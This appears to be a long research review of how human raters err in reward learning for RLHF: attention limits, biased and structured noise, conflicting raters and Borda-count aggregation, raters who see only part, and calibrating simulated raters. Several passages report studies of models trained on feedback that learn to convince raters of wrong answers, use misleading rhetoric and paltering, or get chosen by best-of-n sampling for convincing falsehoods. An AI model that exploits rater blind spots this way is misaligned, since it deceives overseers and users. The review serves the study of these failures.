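When raters split almost evenly on a pair, the Bradley-Terry model concludes that the two options are about equally good. Another possibility is that one is much better but the difference is hard to see. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models both cases with the formula

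log-odds of choosing A over B = η + β × Δ.

Here Δ is the true utility gap, the gap the rater would find after considering everything relevant. The attention β works like the rationality parameter but can vary between pairs. The default η is any tendency to choose A regardless of its value, for example because A appears first or has a familiar format.

Xing's Proposition 3 states that comparison probabilities alone cannot separate these three quantities. Choose any rewards and any levels of attention, and setting each pair's default to the observed log-odds minus β times the chosen reward gap will explain the data perfectly. In the example above, A wins 38% of the time, which is a log-odds of −0.5. At least three stories fit:

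| Explanation | True gap (A minus B) | Attention | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| B is slightly better | −0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| A is better, but the rater misses most of the correctness | 1 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| A is far better, but the rater barely reads the responses | 10 | 0.1 | −1.5 |

All three explanations predict the same labels, so collecting more labels cannot distinguish them. A larger network would not help either. With a Bayesian prior, the choice among the explanations would depend on the prior alone, and the data would never correct the prior.

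Ruling out defaults helps only with the order of the rewards. Any rewards that agree with the majority on every pair will then fit, because differences in attention can offset the size of each gap. A pair that raters get right 73% of the time could have a gap of 1 and full attention, or a gap of 100 and an attention of 0.01. Inferring utility gaps from error rates therefore depends on attention being the same for every pair.

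The proposition is so strong because it allows attention and the default to differ for every pair. Experimenters can often justify some restrictions on these. For example, showing each pair in random order stops the order from favouring either response on average. Fluency is harder to deal with because it is a property of the response itself.

The rater who misses most of the correctness is a special case that Xing warns about. This rater's attention is 0.25 for every pair, and the default is 0.75 times the difference in fluency. Because the default is a difference between two scores, one for each response, the Bradley-Terry model can include it in the reward. The model then fits the comparisons perfectly, but the reward it learns is wrong.

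Uneven attention can also reverse a ranking when the better option wins most comparisons in every pair. In Xing's example, A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0. In one version, A beats both B and C 60% of the time, while B beats C 88% of the time because the difference between B and C is much easier to notice. If the data contain each pair equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit gives A about 0.98, B about 1.11 and C zero. B's lopsided wins over C raise its score above A's, even though A wins most direct comparisons with B.

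Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds around any loop of comparisons must add up to zero. Data like these can be recognised because their log-odds do not. In this example, A over B gives 0.4, B over C gives 2.0 and C over A gives −0.4, which add up to 2.0. Xing looked for such loops in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the responses of two language models. Excluding ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 32 models. Loops accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, compared with 2.5% expected from sampling noise (p = 0.008).

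The excess is real but small, and limited attention is only one possible cause. The votes come from many people and many prompts, and Xing points out that this mixing alone can produce loops. Passing the test would not show much either, because the rater who misses most of the correctness produces no loops.

### Asking about single responses

Some items also produce more variable impressions than others, which Thurstone's full formula takes into account. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) train a reward model that gives each response a mean reward r and a spread s. The model predicts choices with Thurstone's formula, treating the impressions of the two responses as independent.

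Their Proposition 1 shows that comparisons cannot determine the means and spreads together. Adding a constant to every mean leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, and so does multiplying every mean and spread by the same positive number. This alone is a mild problem, since an ordinary learned reward has the same freedom of level and scale. The problem is worse when there are few responses. Three responses have six unknown means and spreads but only three choice probabilities, so even the relative sizes of the gaps between means are undetermined.

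Their remedy is to ask two extra questions about each response, whether its quality is above a low threshold and whether it is above a high one. Let z₁ and z₂ be the values on the normal curve that correspond to the shares of "yes" answers, and τ₁ and τ₂ the thresholds. Then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s × z₁.

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If 84% of answers put a response above 0 and 50% put it above 1, its mean is 1 and its spread is 1. If the shares for a second response are 69% and 50%, its mean is also 1 but its spread is 2. With comparisons alone, the second response's larger spread could have looked like a smaller advantage over its rivals.

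These anchor questions improved results on four data sets in which raters often disagreed. But the answers came from other reward models or from language models acting as judges, so any bias in those models carries over into the new reward. Anchors also don't address the overlooked correctness, because a rater who misses three quarters of it when comparing responses will probably miss it when judging one response against a threshold.

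### The same error rate, different damage

*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* tested whether it matters which labels are wrong. The experiments used three simulated bodies learning to move: Walker, HalfCheetah and Quadruped. A program labelled pairs of segments without error, and the experimenters then reversed 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels, using various rules to choose which ones. They trained agents with RIME, a method designed to handle randomly reversed labels. RIME removes or reverses labels that conflict strongly with the current learned reward.

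These are the average final returns over five runs with 30% of the labels wrong:

| Which labels are wrong | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random selection | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Pairs with similar behaviour | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Pairs that differ in the force applied at the joints | 625 | 440 | 216 |
| Pairs that the learned reward scores most alike | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| Pairs with similar behaviour and similar scores | 369 | 295 | 156 |

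The standard deviations range from 70 to 228, so many of these differences could be due to chance. The larger differences in HalfCheetah are less likely to be, and they grow when 40% of labels are wrong. The return is then 309 with random flips, but 2 with errors on the pairs that the learned reward scores most alike. With 10% of labels wrong, structured errors gave lower returns than random flips in 83% of cases. But in Walker with 30% wrong, random flips were among the most harmful errors.

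Mistakes on similar segments can do fairly little harm, because similar behaviour usually earns similar rewards. RIME has more trouble detecting mistakes on pairs with close learned scores, since neither label conflicts much with the learned reward. Simulating mistakes on these pairs is useful for finding a method's weak point, but it is an odd way to model a person, because the errors depend on the program's current reward estimate, which a human rater doesn't see.

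The study also used vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, as raters. In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, the smallest model mislabelled 46% of pairs, and the agent reached a return of −201. With the same share of labels flipped at random, the return was −2,237. Most of the model's mistakes were on images that looked nearly the same, so its labels could guide the agent even though they were not much more accurate overall than coin tosses. In a harder task, in which a robot arm pushes a football into a goal, the best model got 30% of pairs wrong and no agent succeeded. The runs with larger models used a single seed, so their returns are only rough estimates.

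The study compared RIME, a noise-robust method, with PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE, which have no explicit way of handling label errors. In 94% of cases in HalfCheetah, 63% in Walker and 56% in Quadruped, RIME was not consistently the best. The study concludes that methods without denoising can outperform a noise-robust one in most settings.

Four equally good methods would each fail to come first 75% of the time, though. Against that baseline, RIME did poorly in HalfCheetah and rather well in the other two tasks. RUNE tended to be the most stable, and SURF was often the worst, perhaps because it uses the learned reward to create extra labels and so multiplies mistakes. The results do support the narrower conclusion that success against random flips doesn't guarantee success against structured errors.

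### Using a few clean labels

If the labels alone aren't enough to detect their bias, outside information is needed. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang et al., 2026) uses a small set of labels known to be correct. The method deals with ratings of single responses, where 1 means good and 0 means bad. It allows each response to have its own probability μ that a good rating turns into a bad one, and its own probability ν that a bad rating turns into a good one.

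A neural network estimates both probabilities for every response. The method then replaces each observed rating R with a corrected value:

(R − ν) / (1 − μ − ν).

With μ = 0.4 and ν = 0.1, a rating of 1 becomes 1.8 and a rating of 0 becomes −0.2. A truly good response gets a 1 in 60% of ratings, so its corrected values average 1. A truly bad response gets a 1 in 10% of ratings, so its corrected values average 0.

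The network learns μ and ν by making the corrected ratings match the clean ones as closely as possible, with responses of similar content paired together. The reward model then trains on a loss that applies the same kind of correction. Pan and colleagues prove that this loss on average equals the loss on clean labels if the estimated probabilities are right and μ + ν is below one.

They kept 5% of the training data clean and corrupted the rest. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the clean test ratings that each model explained. A negative R² means the model did worse than always predicting the average rating.

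| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| One error rate for all responses | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Best competing method | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| CleanRM | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

Letting the error rate vary accounts for much of the improvement over no correction. A language model trained on the corrected reward also scored higher on a standard safety test, at 0.79 compared with 0.67 for one trained on the uncorrected reward.

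The errors in this experiment were partly artificial. The researchers trained a reward model on clean labels and used its predictions to decide how likely each label was to flip, so the errors followed a pattern that a similar model might find easy to learn. The method also works only with single ratings, which the researchers list as a limitation, so an experimenter with comparisons cannot use it as it stands. If the experts who provide the clean labels also overlook correctness, the method will reproduce their bias.

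### When people judge a different quantity

Simulated raters in control tasks usually add up the rewards in each segment and prefer the segment with the larger total, which Knox and colleagues call its partial return. A person might instead judge by regret, meaning how far the actions fell short of the best available ones. An experimenter who expects people to compare totals would count many of that person's answers as errors, and these errors would depend on what each segment shows.

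For example, suppose a delivery van gets a reward of −1 for every move. In the first segment, it makes two moves towards its destination, for a total of −2. In the second, it makes two moves away and picks up a coin worth 1, for a total of −1. The second segment has the higher total, but it leaves the van four moves further from its destination than the first does. Even with the coin, its regret is therefore 3, while the first segment's regret is 0. At β = 1, a rater who compares total rewards picks the second segment 73% of the time, and a rater who compares regret picks the first 95% of the time.

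Knox and colleagues tested this with people recruited on a crowdsourcing site. The task was to drive such a van around a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination gave a reward of 50, and hitting a sheep gave −50. Participants learned the rules and practised driving, with instructions that expressed the rewards in dollars. Each then judged 40 to 50 pairs of segments. The researchers removed people who failed a comprehension test or who preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one, leaving 1,812 judgments from 50 people.

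Each model's cross-entropy loss on held-out data measures how well it predicted people's judgments. The regret model predicted them best, with a loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. People also considered where a segment ended. Among pairs with the same difference in total reward, they tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's position more.

Regret was thus the better model, but not a very good one. A loss of 0.57 is equivalent to always giving the person's actual answer a 57% chance, and a loss of 0.62 is equivalent to giving it a 54% chance. Some of the loss was unavoidable, because participants could also answer that two segments were equally good, and no model can get a loss below 0.69 on such an answer.

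The choice of model also affected the learned rewards. With training sets of roughly 18 to 90 judgments, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the partial return model. With about 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving. This comparison gives the partial return model an advantage, because the researchers collected a second batch of judgments solely to help it. Without that batch, the partial return model led to worse performance than driving at random.

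The experiment can't show that people judge decisions. Each action's result was certain, so regret depended only on the rewards in a segment and on how much the van's prospects changed from start to finish. A person who simply judged how well placed the van was at the end would give the same answers. Distinguishing these two ways of judging would require a task in which results depend partly on chance.

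### Mistaking regret for reward

Suppose people judge by regret but the program assumes they add up rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) show in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* that the program then learns an approximation of the optimal advantage function. This function scores each action by how much worse it is than the best action available in the same situation. The best action scores 0 and all others score below 0.

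Treating these scores as rewards does little harm if they are exact. The scores for a sequence of actions can't total more than 0, and an agent reaches 0 only by taking the best action every time, so the best policies stay the same. The agent can also learn faster, because it finds out immediately whether an action was a mistake. In simulations, agents needed less experience to learn from these scores than from the true reward.

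Comparisons of equally long segments do not determine the constant added to every step's score, and the agent's behaviour can depend on it. If the constant makes the learned scores so high that some loop (a stretch of behaviour that ends where it began) has a positive total, the agent will repeat that loop forever instead of finishing the task. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will end the task even when continuing would be better.

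Knox and colleagues checked this in 1,080 runs on 90 small grid worlds. They compared an agent that treated the scores as rewards with one that took the highest-scoring action in each situation, a choice that adding a constant to the scores cannot change. The two performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, the researchers had correctly predicted the better agent from whether the most rewarding loop had a positive or negative total. In the other two, both agents were close to optimal.

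One partial remedy is to include segments that continue after the task ends, with zero reward for every step after that. This gives the comparisons a fixed reference point and moves the best scores towards zero, though not all the way. An experimenter who simulates regret-based raters should check whether episodes can end early, because the wrong assumption is most harmful there.

Mistaking an advantage function for a reward function usually makes no difference for chatbots, because the standard method compares single responses and trains the policy to maximise the score of each response separately. It would use an advantage function in the same way. The distinction would matter if someone added up the learned scores over a long conversation.

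### Changing how people answer

Researchers can also try to get people to compare segments in the way the model assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, first showed participants in the delivery task each segment's total reward or its regret while they compared segments. About 40 people took part in each version. Those who saw either number gave answers that fitted the corresponding model better than those who saw neither, even though nobody had told them to use it. This works only as a demonstration, because computing the numbers requires already knowing the reward.

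Training people to judge by totals or by regret also worked, with ten participants in each group. Training in regret improved the learned rewards. Training in totals made the answers fit the partial return model more closely, but the rewards learned from them were comparatively poor. Close agreement between raters and the assumed model is evidently not enough if the model discards useful information, as partial return does when labels contain few errors.

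Changing only the question's wording had weaker effects, which were significant for some models and settings but not others. To simulate people, an experimenter therefore has to know what the people were asked as well as what they were shown.

The training did not always carry over to a new task. Participants learned to judge delivery vans, then compared spaceships in a different grid world. Those trained in totals still followed that model more closely than untrained people did, but those trained in regret did not follow the regret model more closely. The regret group also reported more difficulty concentrating and following the method. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a new task had tired them.

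## Raters who disagree, see only part, or can be misled

A simulated rater with added random errors still has one fixed utility function, but real labels usually come from many people, who may want different things. Suppose that 60% of raters always prefer response A to response B by 1 unit of utility, and 40% always prefer B by 5 units. No rater makes a mistake, but the pooled labels favour A only 60% of the time. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to these labels, as if they came from one noisy rater, gives a utility gap of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, in favour of A. Average utility is higher for B, by 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.4.

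More labels don't help, because a single Boltzmann-noisy rater with a true gap of 0.41 would choose A at the same rate. An experimenter who tests a method only on that rater will conclude that it works. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that many developers also replace the labels for each pair with the majority vote. Here the majority vote would erase the minority and leave labels identical to those of an oracle rater who prefers A.

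### How the standard fit combines conflicting raters

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term hidden context for anything that affects the labels but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is, what mood they are in, or which instructions they followed. They prove that when there is hidden context, a reward model fitted in the standard way ranks outcomes by Borda count, the average share of comparisons that an outcome wins against the others. The result assumes unlimited labels, randomly chosen pairs and a separate reward for each outcome.

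Halpern and colleagues give a short proof for the case where a finite best fit exists. As with flipped labels, the best fit predicts each outcome's actual share of wins. The predicted share rises with the outcome's reward, so outcomes that win more often get higher rewards.

If raters make no errors, each one in effect contributes only an outcome's position in their ranking, so strong preferences count no more than weak ones. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises college applicants. Most of its users have high incomes and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, but a minority badly need the information. Mentioning the grant has a higher average utility than omitting it, but a lower Borda count.

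Borda count also favours compromises. In an example from Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, three equally large groups judge summaries of different lengths:

| Summary | Utility to group 1 | Utility to group 2 | Utility to group 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

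The medium summary has the lowest average utility. If nobody makes errors, it still wins two thirds of its comparisons with each of the other two, and the learned reward function scores it 0.69 above both. With Boltzmann errors at β = 1, it comes first by only 0.01. Errors help here because people with weak preferences make more of them, so strong preferences count for more.

The ranking can even depend on which responses the experimenter samples. Shirali and colleagues describe two groups of equal size. One gives three responses utilities of 6, 1 and 4, and the other gives them 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average utility. But if the first two responses are sampled equally often, raising the third's share of the sample from 2% to 4% moves the first response to the top of the ranking, even with unlimited data. A language model that produces many paraphrases of one answer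 changes the sample in the same way, so Halpern and colleagues discuss giving less weight to responses with many near-duplicates.

Hidden context is sometimes harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned ranking matches average utility if the context adds independent noise from the same reasonably shaped distribution to every outcome's utility. Boltzmann noise meets this condition, so a test that adds only Boltzmann errors will not reveal the harm that hidden context can cause.

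Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. A rater who ranks A first, B second and C last, and who sees B as A's only serious rival, can help A by claiming to prefer C to B.

Real reward models don't have a separate reward for every outcome. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Ge and colleagues that a reward linear in fixed features can rank a pair the wrong way round even when every rater agrees about it. The same weights apply to all pairs, so the weights that fit the other pairs better may get the unanimous pair wrong.

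### Keeping track of disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single score. One version learns a mean and a variance, and the other learns a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores. A wide distribution suggests that something hidden affects how people judge the response.

They tested this on a data set in which raters chose the more helpful response for half the comparisons and the more harmless one for the other half. The researchers then gave the reward models pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are meant to trick a chatbot into doing something harmful, and counted how often each model scored the harmful response higher.

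| Reward model | Training labels | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpful | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmless | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Score distribution | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Score distribution, judged by its lowest 1% | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Using the distribution alone made results slightly worse. The improvement came from pessimism, which means judging each response by the low end of its distribution. This suits harmful responses, which some raters strongly reject. It may work poorly for information about the Pell Grant, where raters disagree because a minority gain a lot from it.

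The method does not solve the 60/40 example either. If A wins 60% of the time under two normal distributions, A must have the higher mean, whatever the variances. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from pooled comparisons.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much this can cost. They define distortion as the best possible average utility divided by the average utility a method achieves, for the worst possible population. Each user has utilities between 0 and 1 and answers according to their own Bradley-Terry model. If every user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

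(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β).

This bound is 1.08 at β = 1, 2.5 at β = 5 and 5.0 at β = 10, and it is infinite with oracle users. A method can lose more average utility when users are more reliable, because accurate answers give less information about how much people care.

For large β, the standard method's distortion is at least about β, and it can grow exponentially with β when the policy must stay close to a reference policy. An alternative called Nash learning doesn't learn a reward function and instead looks for a policy that no other policy beats in more than half of comparisons. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is about β/2, the best any method can guarantee. This result is about worst cases, so Nash learning doesn't always choose differently from the standard method. In the 60/40 example, Nash learning without a reference policy also chooses A.

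An easier improvement is to record which labels came from the same person. If every rater in the 60/40 example judges the pair twice, they all repeat their first answer. A Boltzmann-noisy rater who independently picks A 60% of the time would repeat the first answer in only 52% of cases (0.6² + 0.4²). Repeated judgments therefore reveal the two camps, but they can't show how strongly each camp feels unless raters also make errors that depend on the difference in reward between the options. Halpern and colleagues report that under mild conditions, and with a reward linear in known features, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the whole distribution of rater types.

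Shirali and colleagues use a second label from the same person to derive an approximate correction to direct preference optimisation. To go beyond an approximation, they need a label from every type of user on every pair. They can then train the policy directly and reach the right answer in the limit, but their loss uses only the pairs on which all types agree. They prove that any loss that trains the policy directly and is correct in the limit must ignore the pairs on which types disagree. The alternative is to train a separate reward model for each type.

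### Raters who see only part

A rater can also misunderstand what happened. In an early experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping a ball. Sometimes the hand only appeared to grasp the ball because it was between the ball and the camera, so the raters rewarded the wrong behaviour even though they had the right goal in mind.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose treating feedback as a judgment of what the rater believed happened. They describe behaviour by a list of features, such as "grasped the ball", each with a strength. The rater has a fixed weight for each feature. The true return is the sum of the weights times the real feature strengths, and the rater's feedback is the same sum calculated with the strengths the rater believes in. Someone who knows what the rater believed can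 infer the weights from the feedback, then apply them to what really happened.

Suppose a cleaning robot tidies rooms and sometimes breaks vases, and the rater gives a tidied room a weight of 5 and a broken vase −8. After one video, the rater believes the robot tidied a room and broke nothing, and reports 5. After another, the rater believes it tidied a room and broke a vase, and reports −3. The difference, −8, is the weight of a broken vase, even if the rater was wrong about what happened in both videos.

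If the rater never believes that a vase broke, the feedback is the same whether the weight is −8 or 0, so more feedback can't distinguish the two. This does no harm if the robot can't break vases. Lang and Forré prove more generally that the feedback determines the true return if the rater's beliefs, across all the observations, linearly cover the combinations of features that can occur.

The same approach would correct the weight learned from the earlier rater, who registers only a quarter of a response's correctness. Dividing the learned weight of 0.25 by 0.25 gives the true weight of 1. But the researcher can't get that factor from the labels, as Xing's result on attention implies, and needs to learn it some other way.

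This is the main obstacle to using the theory. The theory also assumes, for simplicity, that raters report the believed return as a number. Comparisons would provide less information, and those from an oracle rater might reveal only the order of the believed returns. Lang and Forré accept that nobody can write down a person's beliefs exactly, and show that a broader model can replace the true one if it can represent every return and feedback function the true model allows and still leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large neural networks, but have not tried it.

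Simulating raters who see only part of what happens doesn't require solving any of these problems. The experimenter computes the labels from what the simulated rater believes and scores the policy by what actually happened.

### Raters misled by what they judge

Raters' partial view becomes more dangerous when the policy is trained on the resulting reward. Suppose 1% of a model's responses contain a convincing falsehood, and the learned reward repeats the raters' mistake by scoring these responses above all others. Best-of-n sampling, which returns the highest-scoring of n responses, would then return such a falsehood about 10% of the time at n = 10, 63% at n = 100 and over 99% at n = 500.

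*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) is the best-known evidence that this happens in ordinary training. It reported that models trained on human-like feedback to answer questions about long stories or write programs became better at convincing people that their answers were right without becoming more accurate.

Researchers who later inspected the code found that, in the story task, it cut each story to 482 tokens (pieces of words), usually too few to answer the question, and gave the reward model none of the story. Under these conditions, a policy can only guess and argue persuasively. When the researchers gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering, accuracy rose together with the reward.

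They reran only one setting and did not repeat the human study. When they restored the truncation but kept their other changes, accuracy fell considerably, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so the missing text can't be the whole explanation. The original team replied that truncation is common practice and that they had withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, because a hurried person can't check a long text either.

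That is a fair reason to limit the judge, but it doesn't justify limiting the policy, which can read the story in normal use. The experiment still shows what a policy may learn when neither it nor its judge can find the truth, but it is weak evidence about training where the policy could earn a high reward by being right.

In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on feedback raised the share of responses with the top satisfaction rating to more than 80%, an increase of 48% over the original model. On a benchmark called Marketplace, the trained model also used more empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). Satisfaction and misleading language rose together, but that alone doesn't establish that the misleading language caused the higher ratings.

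Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how firmly people hold their judgments. Fifty participants compared chatbot responses and then explained their choices. In four trials each, the explanation page secretly showed the rejected response as the chosen one. Participants missed 91% of the swaps, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected response. The original choices could still have been sound, since the swaps came afterwards, but the experiment shows that asking raters to justify a label is a poor check on it.

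Language models used in place of human raters have a different weakness. When Wu calmly told 15 models that they had chosen the response they had rejected, nine almost always disputed the claim. But among the 13 models tested without a procedural flaw, the median model changed its choice 91% of the time when explicitly pressured to.

### Raters who change

Every label from a simulated rater with a fixed utility function reflects the same preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some human labels don't express a stable preference. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion. Others form an opinion on the spot that depends on the question's wording or on what they saw just before.

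In one study, removing the least consistent raters from two data sets of people's judgments about AI responses changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moved mean ratings by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. Removing any group of raters would overturn some close majorities. The inconsistency also leaned in one direction, which is more worrying because averaging would not have removed it. Consistency checks also miss raters who always take "helpful" to mean "comforting" when the researchers meant "informative".

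*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes looking for a slower change, hypothesizing that stressful work, such as hours of reviewing disturbing material, may gradually alter what raters reward. If each rater's state varied independently around a stable average, the effect would mostly cancel out. A lasting shift in one direction would survive averaging even if the raters were independent. Shared conditions could also make raters' errors correlated, so each extra rater would add less information. With a correlation of 0.1, the average of 100 raters is about as precise as the average of nine independent ones.

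No data yet support the proposal. It sets out five predictions and a plan to examine publicly available chatbots for an intense style that validates the user's emotions, which may be a trace of the effect. Finding that style would be hard to interpret, since a chatbot could acquire it in many other ways. Showing raters the same pairs at the start and end of a shift would test the hypothesis more directly. Existing data sets are of little use for testing it because they seldom record workload, breaks or what the rater had read earlier.

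### Is bias worse than noise?

The first reason to think bias is far worse than random noise is that it can be hard to distinguish from a preference. Random noise is easy to model because one number can describe it, but a bias has a structure, and a preference can have the same structure. Suppose people value a lamp at $20, but move a fifth of the way towards any number they have just heard. If the numbers average 70, the stated prices average $30, and noise with a mean of zero can't account for that. One explanation is that people value the lamp at $20 and have a bias. Another is that they have no bias and really do value a lamp more after hearing a high number. Both explanations predict the same prices and are about equally complicated, so neither more data nor favoring simpler theories can decide between them. Nearly everyone would choose the first, but because of what they know about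 people, not because of the prices.

Neural networks can learn to recognise handwritten digits from data with twenty random labels for every correct one. If they can tolerate that much error, one might expect a modest bias in human ratings to cause only a modest loss.

If an image has one correct label and twenty random ones spread over ten digits, each digit gets two random labels on average. The correct digit is then still the most common label, with three against two for each wrong digit. If the wrong labels were all the same digit, two for each correct label would be enough to teach the network the wrong answer. Similarly, when comparisons are flipped at random 30% of the time, the better outcome in every pair is still more likely to be preferred, but a bias that causes the same number of errors can completely reverse 30% of the pairs.

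Which comparisons are mislabeled also affects what a reward model learns. Wu reversed 30% of the labels in a data set of human comparisons. Reversing the labels of the clearest pairs flipped 23% of a small reward model's preferences, while reversing those of the closest pairs flipped 40%. Reversing half of all labels at random flipped 44%.

*On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* is a dialogue about how much this matters. It discusses Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that human raters make regular, predictable errors, and that a system which perfectly learned and maximised the rewards they assign would kill them. The participant who defends the claim says that "bias" is too mild a word. This participant thinks an approximate reward would be fine if it were roughly right everywhere, with some leeway for outcomes that are terrible on any account, but that human ratings are wildly wrong in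 some situations and strong optimisation will push towards those situations.

The sceptical participant asks why a reward that is slightly off in a predictable direction should be catastrophic rather than just harmful. Training rewards much that is good along with what only looks good. With enough varied examples, the learned concept might be pinned down in every respect people care about, even if it isn't exactly right. Supporters of this view can add that a language model starts from human text, and that a KL penalty keeps it close to where it started.

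Both sides can accept the earlier example of the convincing falsehoods, in which best-of-10 sampling selects a falsehood a tenth of the time and best-of-500 sampling nearly always does. A bias that is tolerable under light optimisation can dominate under heavy optimisation, whereas random errors that leave the ranking correct don't give optimisation an error to exploit. At equal error rates, bias is therefore more concerning than noise. Whether it leads to catastrophe depends on how badly people misjudge the outcomes a policy can reach and how hard the policy searches, neither of which can be determined from the labels.

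### Experts whose labels may need reversing

One kind of bias is almost useful. An expert who is reliably wrong provides as much information as one who is reliably right, provided that someone knows to reverse the labels. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, learn a shared reward together with a trust value α for each expert:

P(expert prefers A to B) = logistic(α × (r(A) − r(B))).

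Here α works like β, except that it can be negative. A negative α means the expert tends to be wrong, so the program should reverse the labels.

Changing the sign of every reward and every α leaves all the probabilities the same. The labels therefore fit equally well whether the reward is right and the expert is hostile, or the expert is right and the reward has the wrong sign. An agent trained on a reward with the wrong sign pursues the worst outcomes.

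Hosseini and colleagues resolve this by assuming that reliable experts outnumber hostile ones. They start with every reward at zero and equal trust in everyone, so the majority decides the direction of the first update. Later updates reinforce it. In simulations with 200 random starts, they counted how often the learned reward pointed the right way:

| Experts | Rewards start at zero | Rewards start large and random |
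|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 hostile | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 hostile | 0% | 62.5% |

With ten experts, the method found the right direction about 99% of the time when reliable experts outnumbered hostile ones, but it failed when reliable experts were in the minority. An expert who was hostile only some of the time got a trust value near zero, so that expert's labels had little effect. In simulated robot tasks with a reliable majority, the method led to better policies than treating all experts alike.

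The method fails when raters share a bias, because experts who all overlook the same errors agree with one another and receive high trust. It can also fail when raters genuinely disagree. In the 60/40 example, the first update would favour A. The program would then assign negative trust to the raters who prefer B and reverse their labels, so everyone would appear to prefer A.

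## Measuring human raters and setting the simulated one

An experimenter can build any of these errors into a simulated rater, but the right amount of each depends on what people do. Many experimenters use a single borrowed number instead. Two examples from 2023 both use a rate of 25%, which in neither case is a measure of how often people make mistakes. Coste, Anwar and colleagues, in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, mislabelled 25% of their training data because people often disagree about 25% of comparisons. *AlpacaFarm*, a simulator of human feedback, uses the same rate because it was the lowest one tested that caused overoptimisation.

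Measuring how human raters err takes a small separate study. The experimenter collects repeated labels on the same pairs, looks at how disagreement changes with the utility gap between the two options, and works out which kinds of error would produce that pattern. The experimenter then sets the simulated rater to make those errors and tests it against new human labels.

### Collecting repeated labels

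Consistency can't be measured from the usual single label per pair. Calibrating the simulated rater requires several people to judge the same pairs, and some of them to do so twice. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest adding a small set of repeated items to ordinary data collection. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a study of which actions people prefer from a robot, repeated 20 of its 1,800 scenarios and used the same 20 for everyone, so that differences in consistency came from the people and not the questions.

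*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) repeated pairs after a long delay, with the two responses in reverse order. The delay makes it harder to remember the first answer. Reversing the order reveals raters who favour one side of the screen, since one who always picks the left response will contradict himself on every repeated pair. The study also included pairs of identical responses to catch people who weren't reading.

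A few labels give only a rough estimate of how raters split on a single pair. If a share p of the population prefers one response, *Judging with Confidence* (2025) gives the variance of the share among m randomly chosen raters as p(1 − p)/m. With five raters and a true share of 70%, the standard error is about 20 percentage points. The experimenter therefore has to pool pairs with similar gaps. With two labels on each of 200 such pairs, an estimated disagreement rate of 25% has a standard error of about 3 points.

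### Why disagreement is not error

Suppose two raters are each right with probability p, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = p² + (1 − p)².

If two raters err independently and at the same rate, 75% agreement means each is wrong about 15% of the time. If each were wrong 25% of the time, they would agree only 62.5% of the time. Imitating the 25% disagreement that Coste and colleagues had in mind therefore requires flipping about 15% of labels. Their choice of 25% isn't absurd, because they also cite agreement rates as low as 60%, which would imply an error rate of 28%. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) quotes agreement of 76% for summaries and 73% for answers to instructions, which imply error rates of about 14% and 16%.

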